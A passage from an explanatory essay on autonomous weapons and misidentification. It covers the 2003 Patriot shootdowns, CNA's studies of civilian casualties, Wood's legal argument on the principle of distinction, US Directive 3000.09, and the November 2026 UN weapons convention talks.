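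The 2003 shootdowns show how some safeguards against misidentification can fail. An independent sensor had identified the F/A-18s correctly, but the information did not affect the decision to fire. The Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures for returning aircraft, but the people who wrote them had not accounted for the Patriot positions. A return corridor planned around those positions would have protected the jet without delaying the Patriot crew. However, an opponent may learn where the corridor is and send a missile through it, so planners would have to move it often.

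Keeping the launchers on standby made holding fire the default. That default would have worked better if returning a launcher to ready and firing it had required separate commands.

How cautious the default should be depends on what each error costs. A crude rule is to fire when the probability *p* that the target is real satisfies

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

where *A* is the number of lives lost by firing wrongly and *M* the number lost by wrongly holding fire. If a mistaken shot kills two aircrew and a missile that gets through kills 20 soldiers, the rule favours firing at any probability above 9%. For a drone hunting trucks, a mistake might kill five civilians while an escaped truck costs one life later. The threshold then rises to 83%. The rule leaves out the law, including the presumption that a doubtful person is a civilian, but it shows why an interceptor and an attack drone should not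 have the same default. An attack drone can usually wait. A missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 90 kilometres during a one-minute check.

An interceptor therefore has to rely more on safeguards that work before the alarm, such as narrow classification criteria, safe corridors and shared tracks. Teams playing the opponent can test all of these in advance. They could imitate the radar interference that, in Hawley's account, created the false track, or fly a drone with the profile of an anti-radiation missile. But testing cannot rule out very rare faults. As with emblem tests, excluding an error that occurs once in a million observations would take about three million observations without a mistake. Tests also go out of date, as classifiers do when the other side repaints its trucks.

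### Approving every shot

Some campaigners want a person to approve each engagement. The case for this is stronger when an opponent is trying to deceive the weapon than when the only risk is an ordinary fault. People and software make different mistakes, so an opponent who hands out patterned bags to fool a classifier still has to deceive the person watching. A person may also know something that no sensor recorded, such as that a wedding is planned in the village. Requiring approval also slows the weapon down, so someone may notice a fault before a whole fleet repeats it, and it identifies a person who can be held responsible for the attack.

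CNA argues from US combat records that having a human approve the shot is not enough, though it does not dispute that human judgement is essential. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In 2011, for example, soldiers in Kunar province saw four people on a ridge, close to a position fighters had used to attack them before. One seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack that killed one girl and wounded four, all of whom had been cutting grass with sickles.

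Of the 109 US casualties that CNA counts from major combat in Iraq in 2003, 19 came from American or allied fire. Near Basra, two US pilots saw orange on a column of vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel that marks friendly forces. Their controller told them that no friendly troops were nearby. They decided that the orange objects were rockets, attacked, and killed a British soldier. The pilots had seen evidence that the vehicles were friendly, but the controller's confident report persuaded them to reinterpret it.

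Such errors have continued. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's inquiry found the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the ship's command team could not help him regain it. The group of ships had been under attack and had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The opponent's real attack had made the crew more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, even without deception.

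CNA's evidence is incomplete because it covers only failures, and nobody has a comparable count of the attacks that people stopped. In one of its cases, the 2010 strike on vehicles in Uruzgan, helicopter pilots limited the harm by ceasing fire when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that they were women. There had already been 23 civilian casualties, but a program that had labelled the vehicles a "convoy" might have continued. The figure of half of all casualties also can't be read as an error rate, because it doesn't include the number of correct decisions.

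The centre recommends making more of the decisions earlier, when people have time. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan planned operations with more attention to civilian risk. It studied normal activity in an area and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery or bombing. Civilian casualties from its operations fell, with no apparent loss of effectiveness. People could also have made better decisions beforehand about several causes of the Tornado's loss, such as the software's broad criteria and the aircraft's route.

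Early planning is less effective against deception because an opponent can set up a decoy or move a launcher after the planners have finished. Only the checks made just before firing are then based on the current scene. These checks help most when the operator has a separate source of information and time to use it. Without these, human approval may add little more than delay.

### Wood's objection to the critics

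In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) argues that many critics of autonomous weapons apply the wrong legal standard to the weapons' mistakes. These critics claim that such weapons violate the principle of distinction because they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. Wood replies that distinction mainly governs how people use weapons, so the same weapon may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another.

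Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that might mistake heavy construction vehicles for tanks. Using it near a building site may be unlawful, but the possibility of a mistake does not make the weapon illegal everywhere. Even an attack near the site could be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough, no available weapon is more discriminating and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Wood thinks much of distinction in a battle between uniformed armies consists of recognising objects and uniforms, which machines can do.

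Critics also argue that a machine cannot understand a soldier's intention to surrender. Wood points out that the law protects a person who "clearly expresses" that intention, for example by putting down weapons and raising hands, so an attacker does not have to know what the soldier is thinking. The law also judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they decided. It expects a pilot to recognise less about a wounded soldier than an infantryman standing beside him, and Wood would not demand more of a machine than of a human in a similar position.

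This is a good answer to the blanket claim that autonomous weapons can never comply with the law, but it is less reassuring about an opponent who adapts. Wood argues that a reliable weapon's errors will be fairly predictable, so the commander can choose a suitable place to use it. Deception can change those errors after the commander has chosen, and commanders have been able to foresee that general risk since the toy turtle demonstration.

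The 2003 shootdowns did not violate the principle of distinction, because the victims were military aircrew. But they show a limit of judging people only by what they knew. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules based on the information it had, and clearing the crew did not fix the software or supply the missing codes.

### What US policy requires

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing to establish that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise unintended attacks and the risk of an unauthorised party taking control.

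The directive sets no maximum error rate and does not list the countermeasures that testers must try, so much depends on what they consider realistic. They might include netting and jamming but not 300 patterned shopping bags. The directive also exempts some defensive systems from an additional review by senior officials, including operator-supervised weapons that protect occupied bases from saturation attacks. The exemption reflects how little time such attacks leave, but the Patriot errors of 2003 showed that supervision may achieve little in that situation. Hawley observed that the older requirement for "positive human control" of air defences had sometimes meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

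The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for an update. That period had ended by late September, so a revised text may replace the 2023 requirements.

### What the UN talks had agreed

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Since the mid-2010s, states have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular types of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal.

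On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. The states did not decide whether it would be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will draft the provisions and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

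Most participating governments had wanted more. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was sufficient. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, also lists Israel among the opponents.

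*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

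The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue one outside the convention.

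The mandate lets the experts decide which safeguards to require. In 2018, CNA urged the same forum to focus on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on human control alone. The experts could address both by requiring states to test weapons against deliberate deception and to give operators information that does not come from the weapon's own software. Under the consensus rule, any state could still stop these requirements from becoming binding.
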